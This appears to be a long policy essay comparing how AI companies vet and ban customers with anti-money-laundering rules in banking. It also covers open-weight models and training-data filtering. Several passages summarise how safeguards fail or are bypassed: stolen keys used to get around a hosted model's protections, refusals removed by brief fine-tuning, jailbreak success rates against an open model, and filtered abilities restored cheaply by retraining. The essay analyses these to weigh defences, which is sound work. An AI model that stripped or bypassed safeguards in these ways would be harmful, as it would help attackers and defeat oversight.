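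OpenAI and Anthropic both exclude whole regions. OpenAI's list of supported countries leaves out China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the company warns that it may block or suspend anyone who uses its developer service, or offers it to others, in a country that isn't listed. A company can get around such a list by opening a subsidiary abroad, so Anthropic added an ownership test. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) excludes any company that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported regions, wherever it operates. Anthropic argues that countries like China can legally compel such companies to share data or help the intelligence services, whatever their staff would prefer. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) reports that the rule could affect revenue in the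 hundreds of millions, and that no major US AI company had publicly adopted one like it before.

Anthropic doesn't collect the owners' names in its standard check of an organisation, so it can't apply this rule at that stage. The shell company behind MiniMax's relay would probably have passed the check. The rule becomes useful once an investigator has found the real owner, because Anthropic can then close the account without showing that any particular request was harmful.

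### Audits, cloud companies and resellers

Providers have only weak powers to audit their customers. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require businesses to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify who they are and how they use Claude. But the terms give Anthropic no explicit right to inspect a customer's systems, and a dishonest customer can lie in its answers. Anthropic's *Claude Partner Network Agreement* is stricter. It requires firms in the partner programme to complete periodic compliance certifications on request and to immediately report any government investigation into them, including over sanctions or export controls.

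Many businesses use Claude through a cloud company. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* requires customers who choose Claude on Amazon's service for renting AI models to accept Anthropic's own rules on use, regions, identity and resale. But Amazon does much of the enforcement. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon keeps all Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days, though eligible customers are exempt until 31 December. Software checks the traffic, and Amazon's staff may review what it flags. If they suspect a violation, they may email the customer questions, and Amazon may suspend a customer who doesn't reply.

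Amazon doesn't share the stored conversations with Anthropic. This protects customers' confidentiality, but if an attacker splits a project between an Anthropic account and an Amazon account, neither company can read all of it. Amazon's terms do let it tell a model's maker other things about how a customer uses the model, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms.

OpenAI used to review developers' apps before launch. In late 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval, then stopped requiring them to register their apps at all, and relied on monitoring instead. Its current policies require prior approval in certain cases, including national security, intelligence and police uses, and services that give other people direct access to its models. An ordinary app with a feature powered by a model doesn't need approval for that alone. The rule on direct access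 lets OpenAI ban a reseller relay without proving that any of its customers did harm, but a relay that hides what it does won't seek approval.

### What a ban costs the person banned

A ban can hurt an honest customer more than an attacker. An honest developer may lose months of work built around the model. Anthropic forbids banned users from returning through another account, but an attacker will ignore that rule. If an attacker is banned once a month and each new account costs $100, the bans cost $1,200 a year, which a profitable criminal can treat as a business expense.

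Lawsuits add little to this. The provider has to know whom to sue, and a customer can hide behind a false name or a shell company. Even when the customer is known, Anthropic's commercial terms generally cap what either side can recover from the other at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The cap doesn't apply if a victim sues Anthropic over the customer's misuse, because the customer has to cover that claim.

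A provider can sometimes sue people it hasn't yet identified. In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unnamed people over a scheme that used stolen customer keys to get around the safeguards on its OpenAI service. A court let Microsoft seize a website central to the scheme, and in February 2025 the company named four of the defendants, who were in Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The case disrupted the group, but few AI companies have an investigations unit like Microsoft's, and an American judgment is hard to enforce in Iran.

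### Punishing the bank

In banking, governments get around this problem by punishing the bank, since it has a licence and shareholders, while the launderer may be untraceable. TD Bank had to pay a $1.8 billion penalty, and a regulator capped the size of its US retail business. Individual staff can be liable too. In 2017 Thomas Haider, a former chief compliance officer of the money transfer company MoneyGram, agreed to pay $250,000 and to stay out of compliance work at such companies for three years.

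AI companies have no comparable general duty to know their customers. California can fine them up to $1 million per violation for breaking a published safety framework. The EU's AI Act allows tougher penalties, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for developers of general-purpose models who break its rules, including a duty to reduce serious risks from the most capable models. Governments can also hurt a company without fining it. Export controls, for example, took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market for 19 days.

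The size of the penalty affects which customers a firm keeps. In simplified form, a bank keeps a customer when

r > m + p·F

where *r* is the yearly profit from the customer before the cost of extra monitoring, *m* is that cost, *p* is the chance that the customer's crimes lead to a fine, and *F* is the fine. Suppose a small money transfer company earns its bank $20,000 a year and needs $15,000 of extra monitoring. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $100 million fine, the expected fine is $10,000, so the bank loses $5,000 a year on average by keeping the company. It will probably drop the company, even though there is a 99.99% chance that no fine would follow. The bank pays nothing for the harm to families who can no longer send money home.

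If the expected fine is much smaller, an AI company has less reason to drop whole groups of customers and more reason to tolerate a suspicious customer who spends millions. But it may still ban small customers too quickly. A $20 monthly subscription brings in $240 a year, and a few hours of an investigator's time could cost more than that. Even without the threat of a fine, the cheapest response to a suspicious small account is to ban it after a brief review.

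### Sharing information about banned customers

A user Anthropic bans can usually try OpenAI next. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 partly solves this problem for US banks. Suppose a bank suspects that an importer of laboratory equipment is laundering money through an account at another bank. If both banks have registered with FinCEN, the first can ask the second what it knows. Neither needs proof of a crime. The law protects them from being sued for sharing the information, as long as they keep it secure and use it only for permitted purposes, such as deciding whether to keep the customer. The banks can't tell each other whether they have filed a suspicious activity report, and the second bank doesn't have to answer.

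AI companies exchange some information too. In February 2026, Anthropic said it was sharing technical indicators of distillation campaigns with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. An indicator such as a shared login server can help another company find a relay without a list of names. Sharing names would be legally riskier, because AI companies have no equivalent of section 314(b). They might face privacy or defamation claims, and agreeing with competitors to refuse the same customers could raise competition concerns.

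Feldman and colleagues want the companies that host biological AI tools to keep a shared exclusion list, so that when one host bans a person or institution for misuse, the others can see it. They argue that a single host may hesitate to ban a customer who can move to a competitor, and that such a ban deters nobody. The threat of losing every major tool at once would also give universities a strong reason to supervise their scientists.

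Enforcing each other's bans would make providers' bans much more effective, but it would also make mistakes more harmful. Suppose 10 million people each use the same five providers, and each provider wrongly bans 0.1% of them at random. About 50,000 people would receive at least one wrongful ban. Without sharing, almost all of them could still use the other four providers. If every provider automatically enforced every ban, they would all lose access to all five.

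The proposed list of people banned by other companies would consist largely of judgements about who seems trustworthy, although Feldman and colleagues praise anti-money-laundering rules for relying instead on objective lists, such as sanctions lists and criminal convictions. They want a person to review each decision to suspend or revoke access, but they leave appeals to each host. A scientist could therefore win an appeal at one company and still be on the list that the others use.

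The UK already has a list of this kind for fraud. Banks and other members of Cifas, a nonprofit, record people they believe have committed fraud, and the record generally stays for six years. A member needs enough evidence to support a report to the police. People can ask to see their records and challenge them, but many discover the record only when another bank refuses them an account. An AI list would need at least these protections. A leaked record that someone may have tried to build a biological weapon could do far more damage than a leaked fraud record. Providers could limit the harm by treating another company's ban as a reason to review an account, then deciding for themselves whether to close it.

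### How many customers banks drop

The US Treasury's 2023 *De-Risking Strategy* found that de-risking most often affected small and medium-sized money transfer businesses, charities working in dangerous places, and foreign banks that send few payments through American ones. It named profitability as the main factor in banks' decisions. That fits the simplified calculation above, since compliance costs and the risk of a fine both reduce profit.

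In a World Bank survey published in 2015, 28% of money transfer companies and 45% of their agents said they could no longer get banking services. The companies with the most to complain about may have been more likely to respond. *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* (Rice, von Peter and Boar, 2020) avoids this problem by using payment records. It found that the number of active correspondent banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, and that banks withdrew more from countries with weak controls on illicit money. Regulators presumably wanted some of this withdrawal, but it also cut off honest people in those countries, who had the fewest alternatives.

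UK banks closed about 343,000 accounts in 2021–22, up from about 45,000 five years earlier, according to figures the financial regulator released under freedom of information law. Fraud also grew over this period, so many of the closures may have been justified. More recently, eight large banks told Parliament's Treasury Committee they had closed more than 140,000 small business accounts in a year, or 2.7% of the total. These figures include closures for ordinary reasons, such as a business shutting down, so they don't show how many customers the banks wrongly dropped.

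Banks also turn customers away for reasons other than fear of fines. In December 2025, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US banking regulator, reported that the nine largest national banks had restricted services to lawful industries, such as firearms and cryptocurrency, between 2020 and 2023. Some of those restrictions reflected the banks' own values or concern for their reputations. A company that can refuse customers for one reason can also refuse them for others, and AI companies face even fewer legal limits on doing so than banks do.

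### Russian passports and independent researchers

In October 2026, people with Russian passports reported losing their Claude accounts after identity checks. One was a subscriber who used Claude for software development and lived on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude. The subscriber said Anthropic suspended the account immediately after they submitted their passport, two days after taking a payment. Users in Georgia and Armenia described similar experiences, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026), which relayed reports from the Russian news site Meduza.

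Nobody has confirmed that nationality was the reason. Anthropic's published rules don't exclude Russian citizens, and the company hadn't publicly addressed the complaints. According to an unauthenticated message one user shared, automated systems had found many signs of policy violations and staff had reviewed them. The accounts might have shown other warning signs, such as logins from Russia. People who passed the check with a Russian passport also had little reason to post about it. To settle the question, Anthropic would have to compare suspension rates for Russian and other passports among otherwise similar users.

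If nationality did play a part, the check was a poor substitute for Anthropic's actual rule. That rule concerns where people are and who owns their company, and a passport shows neither. An honest person would also find the mistake unusually hard to escape, because they can't change nationality as easily as an attacker can buy another account.

Some programmes give researchers without an institution no way to apply. OpenAI's life science programme, for example, accepts only selected institutions. Feldman and colleagues would let a university sponsor an independent scientist, but the university would have to vet the scientist, supervise the work and risk its own standing. It would gain little in return, much like a bank serving a small money transfer company. Feldman and colleagues suggest that a refusal to sponsor is itself a sign of risk, but it could just as easily mean that the university's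 lawyers were cautious or that the scientist knew nobody there.

They also argue that people outside institutions have little need for tools that could design a pandemic pathogen, because testing a design takes a laboratory. That is a good reason to restrict the most dangerous tools, but a weaker one to restrict a general model that a retired virologist might use to check a published paper.

### How appeals work

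To appeal a ban, a Claude user logs in to the banned account and fills out a form, which goes to Anthropic's safeguards team. If Anthropic has paused a whole organisation, a member can request a review from the login screen. Banned users can generally export their data, though Anthropic may restrict this depending on the violation. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* says replies are taking longer than normal and gives no deadline. OpenAI also accepts appeals.

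Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That was almost eight times as many as in the previous six months, and the company doesn't explain the increase.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned bans as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
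| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Appeals against Anthropic's bans were about three times as likely to succeed in 2026 as in either half of 2025, when the company banned far fewer accounts. They were also more than twice as likely to succeed in 2026 as in late 2024, when Anthropic overturned 1,500 bans. The company may have been making more mistakes, or it may have become better at correcting them. Some appeals may also concern bans from an earlier period.

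The 42,000 overturned bans probably undercount the people wrongly shut out, since there was only about one appeal for every 29 bans. But the 11% success rate for appeals shouldn't be applied to all 11.4 million bans, because many of those accounts may have belonged to spammers or relays, whose operators had little reason to appeal. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the bans concerned weapons or hacking, so the figures can't show how often it mistakes a biologist or a security tester for an attacker.

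The company could afford to review appeals properly. At ten minutes each, 398,000 appeals would take about 66,000 hours, or the work of roughly 80 people for half a year. Obvious spam would take less than ten minutes, which would leave more time for difficult cases.

An appeal can also require the user to provide more personal data. In June 2026, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to let it ask some users for a government ID and a selfie. A spokesperson said this applied to a small group whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and was meant to give them a way to appeal, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). If the Russian passport holders' reports are accurate, they lost their accounts just after this step.

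Storing IDs carries its own risk. Discord, a chat service, let users appeal by submitting government IDs when its software wrongly estimated that they were under age. *Age Verification is an AI Cybersecurity Problem* (Kolas, 2026) recounts how hackers then broke into a Discord contractor and exposed about 70,000 of those IDs.

Bank customers in the UK have stronger rights than Anthropic's business customers. For contracts made since 28 April 2026, a bank generally has to give 90 days' notice and a specific reason before it closes an account, with exceptions for suspected serious crime. Customers who disagree can complain for free to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is independent of the banks and can order compensation. Anthropic gives business customers 30 days' notice if it ends a contract without alleging a violation, but it can suspend them at once if it reasonably believes they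 have broken the rules. Under its terms, it owes them nothing for losses a suspension causes, and a business that wants an outside decision generally has to go to private arbitration.

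## Models whose weights anyone can download

A customer who loses an appeal against a ban can still download another company's open-weight model. Developers of these models publish the weights, so anyone can copy them and run the model on their own or rented computers. Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek have released models this way, and Amazon released one on 1 December 2026.

Account-level safeguards disappear when people download a model's weights and run it themselves. The developer doesn't know who is using the model, has no log of their requests and has no account to ban. A licence can forbid misuse, but the developer will rarely learn that somebody has broken it. Constantin (2026) points out in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the developer also can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

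Hosting companies that run open models can keep accounts and logs like any other provider, so some protections remain when people use the models this way. Many people will, because the largest open models need a lot of hardware. But a banned user can move to a less careful host or download the model. The shared exclusion list that Feldman and colleagues proposed for biological tools would not affect someone who runs their own copy. This is a serious gap for specialised biology models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers typically release these models with open weights, and that they are smaller than frontier systems and easier to modify.

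Open weights also have benefits. Researchers can study the model directly, and users don't depend on the developer to keep it running. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose disease in cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. They could not use it in the field if it required an online account check.

### Why refusals and classifiers don't last

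Someone who downloads a model can run it without the content classifier and fine-tune away the trained refusals. Removing the refusals is usually quick, because refusal training changes how a model responds without removing most of its knowledge.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) reported that ordinary safeguards broke after a handful of training steps, which are small adjustments of the weights. It proposed a training method meant to make safeguards withstand such changes. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reported that, in later tests, this method also struggled to resist further training and damaged the model's other abilities.

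Attackers may not even need to retrain the model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of an open model that Zhipu released in August. Simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers published this for Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the comparison.

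Removing safeguards will also likely require less skill over time. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that AI agents will increasingly be able to do the engineering, which would leave cost as the main barrier.

### Removing dangerous material from the training data

Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data, a model-level safeguard that remains in place after someone downloads the weights. That person can still train away the model's refusals, but gains much less by doing so because the model never learned the material.

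To test this, O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights). A first filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list related to dangerous biology. In the strictest version, the team removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set and 9% of the set for a shorter final stage. In a milder version, the team ran the flagged documents from the final stage through a small classifier and kept those it classified as harmless, which reduced removals from that set to about 5%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

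The team tested the models on facts related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves. A model could score 46% on the standard multiple-choice test without knowing the subject, by always picking the longest of the four answers. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a harder test in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. On the harder test, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

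The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of related biology text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. Training on unrelated text didn't weaken the filter's effect, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, an alternative method that disrupts a finished model's internal processing of harmful content.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that somebody gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences worked when they both retrained the model and supplied the passage. They note that a person who can find such a passage could read it themselves, so the model may add little. This is less reassuring if the person is a novice who needs the passage explained.

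A provider of a closed model could use this weakness to support vetting. It could filter the training data, then let only trusted customers connect the model to a database of dual-use material.

For an open model, 10,000 steps of retraining is a low barrier. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter would take less than $100 of computing if the attacker had suitable text and the skill to use it. The text may be harder to get, since the research documents and test questions used in the experiment cost over $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material could be harder to assemble. The largest open models also have hundreds of times as many parameters as the one in the experiment, so retraining one would presumably cost far more.

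Data for restoring a removed ability is easier to find for models that work directly with genes and proteins, because many viral sequences are public. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, excluded from its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) trained Evo 2 further on genomes of these viruses, and it improved at some dual-use tasks. They had no unfiltered version of Evo 2 for comparison, so they couldn't measure how much of the missing ability had returned.

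*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that Evo 2 could learn to predict the sequences of a virus species missing from its training data after further training that included only that species' relatives. With less than an hour of this training on one advanced chip, it predicted them about as well as harmless sequences of a kind in its original training data. Predicting a sequence is much easier than designing a working virus, so this result doesn't show that the model had become dangerous.

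Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of several sizes, with and without viral proteins, a comparison that was impossible with Evo 2. Filtering out the viral proteins made the larger models worse at predicting the effects of mutations in those proteins but barely changed performance on other proteins. Further training on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, and it cost about $80 for the largest model and less for the smaller ones. Filtering a biology model's training data may therefore stop a casual user, but it won't stop a skilled person who has the sequences.

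In October 2026 Moonshot announced that it had filtered material related to cyberattacks out of the training of a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before publishing the weights. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without the filter solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, so the filter removed only about a sixth of the improvement.

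The filter may have had a small effect because exploiting software depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Moonshot may also have applied it too late. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, the filter could not remove what the base model had already learned. O'Brien's models, by contrast, were never trained on most of the dangerous material.

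One developer's restraint also achieves little if its competitors don't follow. According to Moonshot, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so an attacker who wanted the stronger hacking model could have downloaded DeepSeek's.

### How far open models are behind

Vetting the users of a closed model can stop an attack only if the attacker needs that model. Someone who fails the identity check can use an open model instead if one is good enough. The value of vetting therefore depends on how far the best open models are behind the best closed ones.

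By the latest estimate, open models are 93 days behind closed ones in general capability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the score of the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on a general index of AI progress. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it had grown to 93 by 3 December because no better open model had appeared. The research group Epoch AI used a different index and found an average gap of four months in the first part of 2026.

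The gap seems to be wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, then the best open model, scored about as well as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute had previously estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights after Barry's estimate, so the gap may have narrowed. None of these estimates covers biology.

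Public tests may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions are harder for developers to train on.

An open model can be dangerous even if it is far behind the leading models. British and American government testers had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, and it completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models. They still concluded that it could autonomously attack small, poorly defended company systems if someone directed it to do so and gave it initial access, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

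### Whether a few months' lead is worth having

The best argument that open models make vetting pointless is that they already have dangerous capabilities. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the open model GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six recent releases, at a computing cost of about $1,000 per attack. An identity check on Claude or ChatGPT does nothing to prevent attacks made with an open model, but it still takes up honest users' time and reduces their privacy.

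Attackers still use closed models, however, including the hackers whose accounts Anthropic banned and those who used a stolen AI key. If open models had suited them equally well, they would have had little reason to risk being noticed. But much of this evidence is older than GLM-5.3, and some attackers may have found closed models more convenient.

The case for vetting is that even a short lead gives defenders time. At first, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. About five months after announcing the model, Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks by itself. Without vetting, attackers could have used Mythos Preview from the day of its release.

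The length of the gap between a new model and a comparable open model matters a great deal. Suppose defenders need five months to find and fix most of the flaws that the new model can discover. With a gap of six and a half months, they finish about six weeks before attackers get the open model. With a gap of three months, attackers have the open model for two months while many of the flaws are still unfixed.

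Defenders also have to get the fixes to users. In the Firefox experiments, the model used the published fixes to locate the flaws. A head start therefore most helps organisations that install updates quickly, and a hospital with old software may gain very little.

In cybersecurity, each new closed model can give defenders a new lead, because they can use it first to look for flaws that earlier models missed. Biology may be different if the main danger comes from a fixed level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a pathogen. Once an open model reaches that level, vetting users of closed models no longer prevents the threat, even if closed models are much more capable by then. Vetting would have delayed the threat by some months, but developing and distributing a new vaccine usually takes longer.

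Governments could try to lengthen closed models' lead by restricting open releases. Mozilla, which supports open models, reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban on American releases alone would not have changed the current gap, because the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is Chinese. By Raschka's measure, the best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed models, almost three months further than Kimi.

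## What anti-money-laundering rules achieve, and how far the comparison with AI holds

A few months' lead over open models is useful only if account checks keep dangerous users out while it lasts. Banks have tried to keep criminals out for much longer than AI companies have. US law has required banks to keep customer records and report large cash transactions since 1970. *Anti-Money Laundering* (Judge and Kashyap, 2024) describes how the rules then grew to cover drug money, terrorism and sanctions, and almost never shrank. By the most quoted estimates, the authorities still recover only about 1% or less of criminal money.

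### How much criminal money the authorities recover

Three estimates come up repeatedly. *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking* (Pietschmann and Walker, 2011), a United Nations report, compared seizures linked to money laundering with the total that criminals launder. Europol's *Criminal Asset Recovery in the EU* (2016) surveyed the national offices that trace criminal property. Pol, a critic of the rules, used round global figures in *Anti-money laundering* (2020), and Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes these figures.

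| Estimate | Money recovered | Criminal money | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pietschmann and Walker | $3.1 billion seized in 38 countries, mostly in 2010 | $1.6 trillion laundered worldwide in 2009 | 0.2% |
| Europol | €1.2 billion confiscated a year in the EU, 2010–2014 | €110 billion a year from illegal markets | 1.1% |
| Pol | About $3 billion a year | About $3 trillion a year | 0.1% |

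The estimates of criminal money are the least reliable figures, because criminals hide their finances. Pietschmann and Walker combined earlier estimates and put laundered money at roughly $1.2 trillion to $2.4 trillion. Their seizure data cover only 38 countries, while the total is worldwide. Even if adding the missing countries tripled the seizures, the share seized would be only about 0.6%.

Europol's figure could be wrong in either direction. Only 15 offices gave figures for confiscated property, and 21 for property frozen but not yet confiscated. For frozen property, Europol excluded the highest and lowest answers each year, averaged the rest, and scaled the result up to the whole EU. That gave €2.4 billion a year, or 2.2% of criminal income. But the highest answer was between €4.4 billion and €9.1 billion every year, and including it would raise the frozen share to roughly 6% to 10%.

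The €110 billion estimate of criminal income, on the other hand, is only 0.9% of the EU's economic output. Pietschmann and Walker put criminal income at 3.6% of output worldwide. If that were true of the EU, the confiscated share would fall to about 0.3%. The exact rates are therefore unreliable, but any of them would have to be wrong by a huge margin for confiscation to count as a success. The Basel Institute on Governance (2025) cited a confiscation rate of about 2%.

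The authorities do far better against drugs than against money laundering. Pietschmann and Walker report that they seize more than 20% of the world's illicit opiates and more than 40% of its cocaine. The two question whether launderers are so much smarter than drug traffickers, and mainly blame the difference on countries that don't apply the rules they have signed. Another likely reason is that an inspector who finds cocaine knows it is illegal, but can't tell a drug dealer's $5,000 from anyone else's by looking at it.

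### What the rules cost and how well countries apply them

Pol compares the $3 billion recovered with more than $300 billion in yearly compliance costs, a ratio of over 100 to one. Judge and Kashyap cite a similar estimate of the cost from a LexisNexis survey: $274 billion in 2022, up from $214 billion two years earlier. LexisNexis sells compliance services, and its figure covers all financial crime compliance, some of which banks would presumably pay for anyway to protect themselves from fraud.

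The ratio also compares the cost of the whole system with only one of its benefits. If a bank report helps convict a trafficker who has already spent the money, the recovery rate doesn't change. Pol argues that the original aim was to prevent serious crime, and complains that nobody set a measurable target for it. If that is the aim, a recovery rate of 0.1% can't show that the rules have failed.

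The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) judges its standards by sending assessors to each country to interview officials and firms and rate its laws against 40 recommendations. The assessors separately rate how well the system works in practice, on a four-level scale from low to high. FATF (2022) found that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws, up from 36% in 2012. But of 120 countries assessed, 97% received low or moderate ratings for how well banks and other private firms prevent laundering. Only 10% supervised those firms effectively, and only 9% did well at stopping criminals from hiding behind companies and trusts. FATF (2025) found that more than 80% of jurisdictions rate low or moderate at recovering criminal assets.

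These ratings are expert opinions, and they don't measure how much crime the rules prevent. Judge and Kashyap point out that the people involved in the assessments often work within the system. Such people have little reason to exaggerate its failures, which makes the low marks more believable.

### Whether the rules deter criminals

Anti-money-laundering rules could deter a lot of crime even if the recovery rate is low. Suppose criminals earn $100 billion a year and the authorities seize 1% of it, or $1 billion. If stricter rules persuaded half of the criminals to give up, the authorities might still seize 1% of the remaining $50 billion, or $500 million. Crime would have halved, but the recovery rate would be the same and the sum recovered would have fallen. Judge and Kashyap make this point about seizures, and conclude that the rules deter some crime compared with having no rules.

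Deterrence is hard to measure because rich countries tend to have both stricter rules and less crime. To address this, Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025), in *No Country for Dirty Money?*, compared countries under FATF review with countries still waiting for one. They could do this because FATF reviews each country about once a decade, in an order it sets well in advance, and countries make over 85% of their improvements in the three years around a review.

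Countries under review detected 31% more money laundering cases, but drug trafficking, human trafficking, corruption and fraud did not measurably change over the next four years. Fracassi and colleagues warn against reading this as proof of failure, because crime data are poor, four years may be too short, and better policing can raise recorded crime even as actual crime falls. The reviews also affected legitimate business, with cross-border trade falling by 3.7% and foreign investment rising by 8.1%.

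The most direct evidence of deterrence comes from a 2020 study of Colombia by Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams, which Fracassi and colleagues cite. It found that criminals deposited less money in banks after enforcement became tougher. The banks then lent less to businesses that had nothing to do with crime. So the rules can make banks less useful to criminals, but the criminals may take their money elsewhere.

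Colella, Maskus and Peri found that stricter rules in Caribbean tax havens reduced offshore links but increased laundering in the United States, according to Università della Svizzera italiana's *Money laundering* (2025). The money went into property and into front companies with few employees and inflated revenues. The laundering seems to have moved, which probably took the launderers some effort or money, so the finding is some evidence that the rules hinder them but poor evidence that the rules reduce laundering overall.

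The system works much better when banks are given the names of the people to look for. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a group of governments blocked or froze more than $58 billion of sanctioned Russians' assets in about a year, according to Judge and Kashyap. They think the banks' existing compliance systems probably helped. Governments had supplied the names, so the banks didn't have to work out which customers were suspicious.

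*How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* (Nazzari and Reuter, 2025), the fullest recent review of the evidence, finds no evidence that laundering is becoming rarer, harder or more expensive, but finds that the system helps investigators build cases against criminal enterprises. This is a fair reading of the record, because defenders of the rules can show that the rules produce useful evidence and sometimes change where criminals put their money, but haven't shown a fall in the crimes the rules were supposed to prevent.

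### What a bank sees and what an AI provider sees

A bank can see that an importer paid a German supplier €40,000, but not what was in the crates. An AI provider can often read the work its model does for a customer. The Moscow procurement manager's purchases might have looked like ordinary trade to a bank, but the briefings Claude wrote revealed their purpose.

This makes account checks more promising for AI, because a reviewer can compare what customers say they do with what they actually do. The advantage is smaller in virology, where harmful and harmless work can look the same. It also depends on the provider or the customer keeping a record that someone can review.

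Reading people's chatbot conversations is also more intrusive than reading their bank records. The US Supreme Court upheld banks' record-keeping duties in the 1970s, but a year of chatbot conversations can reveal far more about a person than a year of bank statements. Judge and Kashyap describe a three-way conflict in banking between catching criminals, protecting civil liberties and letting people have accounts. Protecting civil liberties will probably be a bigger problem for AI providers than for banks.

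### Partial success and permanent harm

A launderer has to keep moving money, so a bank that misses the first 90 payments can still catch the next one. Each payment it stops also reduces the launderer's profit. Much cybercrime is similar. If a gang extorts one company after another and an AI provider stops half of its attacks, the provider has prevented roughly half of the harm.

Catching 90% of launderers would be an exceptional result for a bank, but the same rate could be far too low for an AI provider, because a biological weapon might need to work only once. Suppose 20 groups try to get help from a model, and account checks have a 90% chance of stopping each group, independently of the others. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%.

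A group that gets help is still far from having a weapon. If each such group has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one attack is about 18% without account checks and 2% with them, so checks are worth having even if they miss some people. But they are less promising as the main defence, because a 2% chance of a catastrophe may be unacceptable, while stopping all but 10% of dirty money would be a great success.

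Banks also get a second chance that AI providers don't, because authorities can recover money years later. Europol notes that courts may confiscate property three to six years after the police freeze it. In 2009 the US tax authority offered lower penalties to people who admitted to secret offshore accounts. More than 100,000 people came forward under this and related programmes and paid over $11 billion, some of it on money the authorities had missed for years.

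Account checks are also less promising for AI because much of what banks do is keep records that help someone recover the money later, and no court can confiscate an explanation of how to grow a virus. An AI provider has to stop the answer before the customer reads it. Records still have some use in biology, because a person with instructions also needs materials, a laboratory and time, and the police might reach them before they finish. Records are less useful against a cyberattack, where software could put the answer to use within minutes.

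### Legal duties and voluntary checks

Banks check their customers because the law requires it. FATF says 206 jurisdictions have committed to its standards. It can't force a country to comply, but it can put the country on a public list, and a listed country may lose foreign investment and its banks' links to banks abroad. AI providers mostly vet customers by choice. A user who fails one company's checks can look for a less careful company or an open model, much as the Caribbean money moved to the United States. This makes account checks less promising for AI, at least until the less careful providers have to follow the same rules.

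A legal duty would not be enough, as FATF's own ratings show. One reason is that banks can make good money from launderers. *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (Global Anticorruption Blog, 2025) reports that regulators have fined nearly every large bank in the United States and Western Europe for breaking the rules. It also reports that, in the studies Nazzari and Reuter reviewed, large fines either had no effect on banks' share prices or raised them.

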